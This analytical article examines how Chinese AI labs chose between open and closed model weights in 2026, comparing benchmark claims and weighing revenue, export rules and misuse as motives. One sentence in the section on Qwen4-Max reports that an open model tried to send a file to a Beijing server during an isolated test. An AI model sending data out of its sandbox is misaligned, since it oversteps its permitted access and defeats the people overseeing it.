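Labs' own comparisons need some caution. On another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 66.4, just above Kimi K3.1 Pro's 65.7. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's launch charts for Qwen4-Max gave the same Claude model 59.6 and Kimi 67.2. The two companies therefore gave opposite answers on whether Moonshot had caught up with Anthropic on this test.

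Agent Arena avoids some of these problems by using signals from people's real work with AI agents, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. IT之家 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 work sessions.

The gap has probably grown since the summer. By September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis' index because American companies had launched better models. In late November, the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method since July, partly by giving weight to tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the 18-point gap isn't comparable with July's, but the models had changed too. Tom's Hardware also points to tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in Asia and to stronger defences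 against distillation, and forecasts that the lag could reach nine months.

In July, Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the company AiEnsured told NDTV that the gap between open and closed models was "collapsing exponentially" and would soon be gone, but so far this looks wrong.

### Openings and closings in 2026

The table lists the releases that matter most for the comparison. For open models that first appeared on an API, it gives the date the weights were released, where known.

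| Date in 2026 | Company | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1 April | Alibaba | Qwen3.6-Plus | Private |
| Spring | Z.ai | GLM-5-Turbo | Private |
| 20 April | Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | Public |
| 24 April | DeepSeek | V4 preview | Public |
| June | Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | Public |
| July (launch) | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Public |
| 13 August | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Public |
| 13 August | DeepSeek | V4 Pro, official version | Public |
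| August | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Public |
| September | DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | Public |
| 4 November | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Public |
| 16 November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Private |
| 20 November | Tencent | Hy4 | Public |
| 4 December | Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Public |

Alibaba has changed direction most often. Press accounts differ on whether Qwen4-Max broke with its past practice. Stan calls the model closed "unlike earlier Qwen flagships", while Lv reported in August that Alibaba had never before published a model from its top tier, Max. Epoch AI's records support Lv, listing Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API.

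Alibaba's best open model was sometimes as good as its closed flagship, so someone could reasonably have called the open one a flagship. In the same records, an open Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, released in July 2025, has almost exactly the same score as Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion. The only Max model Alibaba has released openly is Qwen3.8-Max, under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. It kept the next one, Qwen4-Max, closed.

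Alibaba kept publishing smaller models throughout. It released the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash two weeks after Qwen3.8-Max, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026). When it launched Qwen4-Max, it promised "open-weight, smaller-scale models" from the same series, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*. The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came less than three weeks later under the Apache 2.0 licence, and a compressed version runs on a single graphics card, according to IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*. The model has about 35 billion main parameters, compared with the flagship's 2.4 trillion. The Qwen team says more open models will follow, according to Faisal's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026).

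Z.ai also seemed to be retreating from openness in the spring, when it kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. But it then published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which were among the strongest open models in the world. Its release schedule has reportedly slipped since then because it can't get enough advanced chips.

Moonshot has been more consistent. It said in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that it would release the weights by 4 November, and it released them that day. DeepSeek has published each of its main models, though V4.1 Pro, which it promised in September, had apparently not launched by early December.

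Tencent became more open as Alibaba became less so. In the spring, ChinaTalk described Tencent's flagship models as closed. On 4 November, Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 and promised to publish the weights within days. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reported that Tencent published them on 20 November, four days after Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, which is more permissive than Moonshot's. IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* says the whole Hunyuan language series is now open, but the versions it names go back only to Hy3.

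### Did labs close as they caught up?

There is little evidence that labs withhold models because they are close to the frontier. On 20 April, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.6-Max as a closed model, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 openly the same day. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 and Qwen3.6-Max 150.2. Qwen3.6-Plus, a closed model from a few weeks earlier, has 149.1. These differences are within the margin of error, but nothing suggests that Alibaba had a lead to protect.

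The same was true in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba did not publish those of Qwen4-Max. Kimi appeared to be the stronger model. The two had nearly equal scores on DeepSWE, 75.5 for Kimi and 75.7 for Qwen, but Kimi was far ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, even in Alibaba's own charts.

The timing is also the opposite of what we would expect if labs closed their models as they approached the frontier. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai published strong models in the summer, when the best Chinese model ranked third worldwide. Alibaba closed its flagship in the autumn, after the American labs had moved ahead again.

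Being behind the frontier doesn't reliably make a lab open either. When Tencent launched Hy4, it acknowledged that the model was far behind the best closed models, especially on difficult mathematics and long programming tasks, according to IT之家's *腾讯混元 Hy4 正式版发布*. Tencent published the weights, as one would expect of a lab that is behind. But Baidu keeps Ernie 5.0 private even though it is also behind the American frontier, and ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models private too.

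However, this doesn't show what a Chinese lab would do with a clear lead, because none has had one. Moonshot came closest with Kimi K3. The Wire China reported that within a day of its launch, K3 took first place from Claude Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that ranks models by users' preferences. Moonshot's founder had said in 2024 that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational, but Moonshot did so with K3, if first place on one leaderboard counts as leading. K3 was still third on the broader index, though, and a lead that may disappear within weeks gives a lab little reason to keep its model secret. A lab that was a year ahead would give up far more by publishing.

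### What each explanation predicts

The labs' distance from the frontier is only one possible reason for their decisions about openness. The table lists five explanations, what each one predicts, and which releases fit it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to openness | The lab publishes its best model even when secrecy would pay | DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 | GLM-5-Turbo, Qwen4-Max |
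| Need for revenue | The lab sells its best model and gives away smaller ones | Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-5-Turbo, Qwen4-Max | Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 |
| A laggard's strategy | The lab publishes while it is behind and closes as it catches up | Hy4 | Kimi K3, Ernie 5.0, the timing of Qwen4-Max |
| State control | Labs publish when Beijing encourages it and hold back when it objects | Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen4-Max | The spring closures, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
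| Concern about misuse | The lab withholds or weakens models that could help attackers | The reduced hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4, Qwen4-Max | Kimi K3 |

Every row in the table has exceptions, partly because the table treats five or six companies as if they all had the same motive. Commitment to openness describes DeepSeek fairly well, since its founder promised in 2024 not to close its models and has kept that promise, but it describes Alibaba badly. The need for revenue explains most of what Alibaba has done, except for Qwen3.8-Max, but it doesn't explain why Z.ai published GLM-5.3 when its shareholders were waiting for a profit.

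A need for revenue can also lead a lab to restrict a model without closing it. Moonshot's licence, for example, sets conditions for large companies that host Kimi K3.1 Pro.

State control explains the spring closures poorly, because they came half a year before Beijing proposed export licences for large models. It explains the summer's events better. On 17 July, President Xi called for encouraging open source at the World AI Conference, and less than a month later Alibaba opened a Max model for the first time. But Alibaba could also have been responding to Kimi K3, which had come out the day before Xi's speech.

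The theory that openness is a laggard's strategy is weakest at predicting when labs open and close, but it may explain why openness became common in China. Every Chinese lab was behind when it first published its weights. Labs that started publishing for that reason could continue for others, such as attracting customers and recruits.

### Why Qwen4-Max doesn't settle the matter

Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed does not help distinguish between the explanations, because by November the need for revenue, the draft export rules and the risk of cyberattacks were all reasons to do so.

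Commercial pressure had increased since the release of Qwen3.8-Max. In September, DeepSeek had priced V4.1 Flash so low that the share prices of Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax fell sharply, according to The Straits Times. Alibaba responded with a cheaper flagship, Qwen4-Max. It has as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max but uses a quarter fewer for each token, and the average cost of a task on Alibaba's internal test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. If Alibaba had published the weights, other hosts could have offered the same savings to their customers.

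The draft rules also favoured keeping Qwen4-Max closed. At 2.4 trillion parameters, it is above the proposed limit, so publishing it would require an export licence, while selling access through an API would not. Qwen3.8-Max is just as large, but Alibaba had published it two months before the draft.

Concern about misuse did too. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data that would have improved the model's attack skills, and trained it further to reduce the risk that it would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Earlier Qwen models had drawn scrutiny. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment.

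Suppose someone thought these three motives were equally likely to be the main one, and gave Alibaba an 80% chance of withholding the model if it wanted revenue and a 70% chance if it was worried about either the rules or misuse. After the launch, the probabilities would be about 36% for revenue and 32% for each of the others. Each started at 33%, so the decision would barely change this person's view of Alibaba's motive.

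Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model. Moonshot faced the same draft rules with a larger model and had also reduced its hacking ability, so the rules and the cyber risk can't fully explain why the two companies chose differently. Revenue is the most natural explanation, because Alibaba can sell a closed model through its large cloud business. But officials might also watch a company of Alibaba's size more closely, or its managers might be more cautious than a startup's.

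Alibaba's technical documents are weak evidence for the same conclusion. TecAdmin noted that Qwen4-Max launched without a technical report or detailed model card. As with GPT-4, fear of misuse better explains why the weights are private than why the company didn't describe the model's general design. The draft rules also cover unpublished architecture and training methods, so they could also explain the omission. Alibaba soon revealed the architecture anyway, by using the same design in the small model it opened on 4 December.

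Alibaba's next steps with Qwen4-Max may reveal more about its motives than the launch did. If it publishes the weights after replacing the model with a better one, as xAI has done with Grok, revenue was probably the main reason for waiting. If it publishes them soon after Beijing settles the licensing rules, while the model is still its flagship, the rules probably mattered more. If it never publishes them, that would be consistent with concern about misuse, although Alibaba also withheld the Max models before Qwen3.8-Max, when Chinese models were weaker at hacking.

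### How the forecasts have fared

Observers disagreed in April 2026 about whether Chinese openness would last. ChinaTalk wrote that China's AI companies were going closed source because they had to make money and neither investors nor the government would pay for open models. It expected that even an astonishing DeepSeek V4 would not change the other labs' finances. It thought some companies would still publish models to attract attention, but that these would be slightly worse than the best Chinese models.

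For several months this forecast looked wrong. Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba all released open models that were among the best in China, and Tencent, which ChinaTalk had listed as closed, joined them in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model on Artificial Analysis' index in late November, is open. Qwen4-Max is the best evidence that ChinaTalk was right about the pressure, because Alibaba, the largest publisher of open models, decided to sell access to this model, its best, instead of releasing it openly.

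Thorbecke made the opposite forecast in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*. She accepted that giving models away didn't pay for training them, but argued that China could lose more by stopping. Open models spread AI through the economy, weaken the advantage American companies hope to gain from their spending, and let labs learn from one another. She expected a mix of open and closed releases, and called DeepSeek's next model the real test.

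DeepSeek passed that test within weeks by publishing V4 under the MIT licence. The predicted mix of open and closed models has also appeared, most clearly at Alibaba, which keeps its flagship closed and releases small open models. This part of the forecast was fairly safe. ByteDance was already closed and DeepSeek already open when Thorbecke made it, so almost any outcome short of a general retreat from openness would have confirmed it. Her claim that China needs to stay open is also harder to check than her prediction that it will, because the benefits she describes go to the whole industry, while Alibaba has to decide whether openness benefits the company itself.

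A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article may have come closest in calling the spring closures the first blip in a slow, years-long transition to a mixture of open and closed models. Alibaba's return to openness in August and its retreat in November fit a slow, uneven change better than a sudden one.

In July, after the launch of Kimi K3, The Wire China published an argument that open models had until then suited both the industry and Beijing, but that limits might now be necessary. Beijing proposed limits three months later. As far as is publicly known, they have not yet stopped any open release, so it is too early to say how much they will matter.

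DeepSeek's V4.1 Pro could be the next test, but it would reveal much only if DeepSeek kept the model closed. DeepSeek's service went down for about five hours in October, which some experts attributed to a shortage of computing power, according to The Straits Times. A company that can't serve all its customers gives up little by letting others host its model, so an open release would fit both a commitment to openness and ordinary self-interest. A closed release would break the founder's promise and turn away users DeepSeek can't serve itself, so it would be a much stronger sign of a change in DeepSeek's plans or in what Beijing allows.
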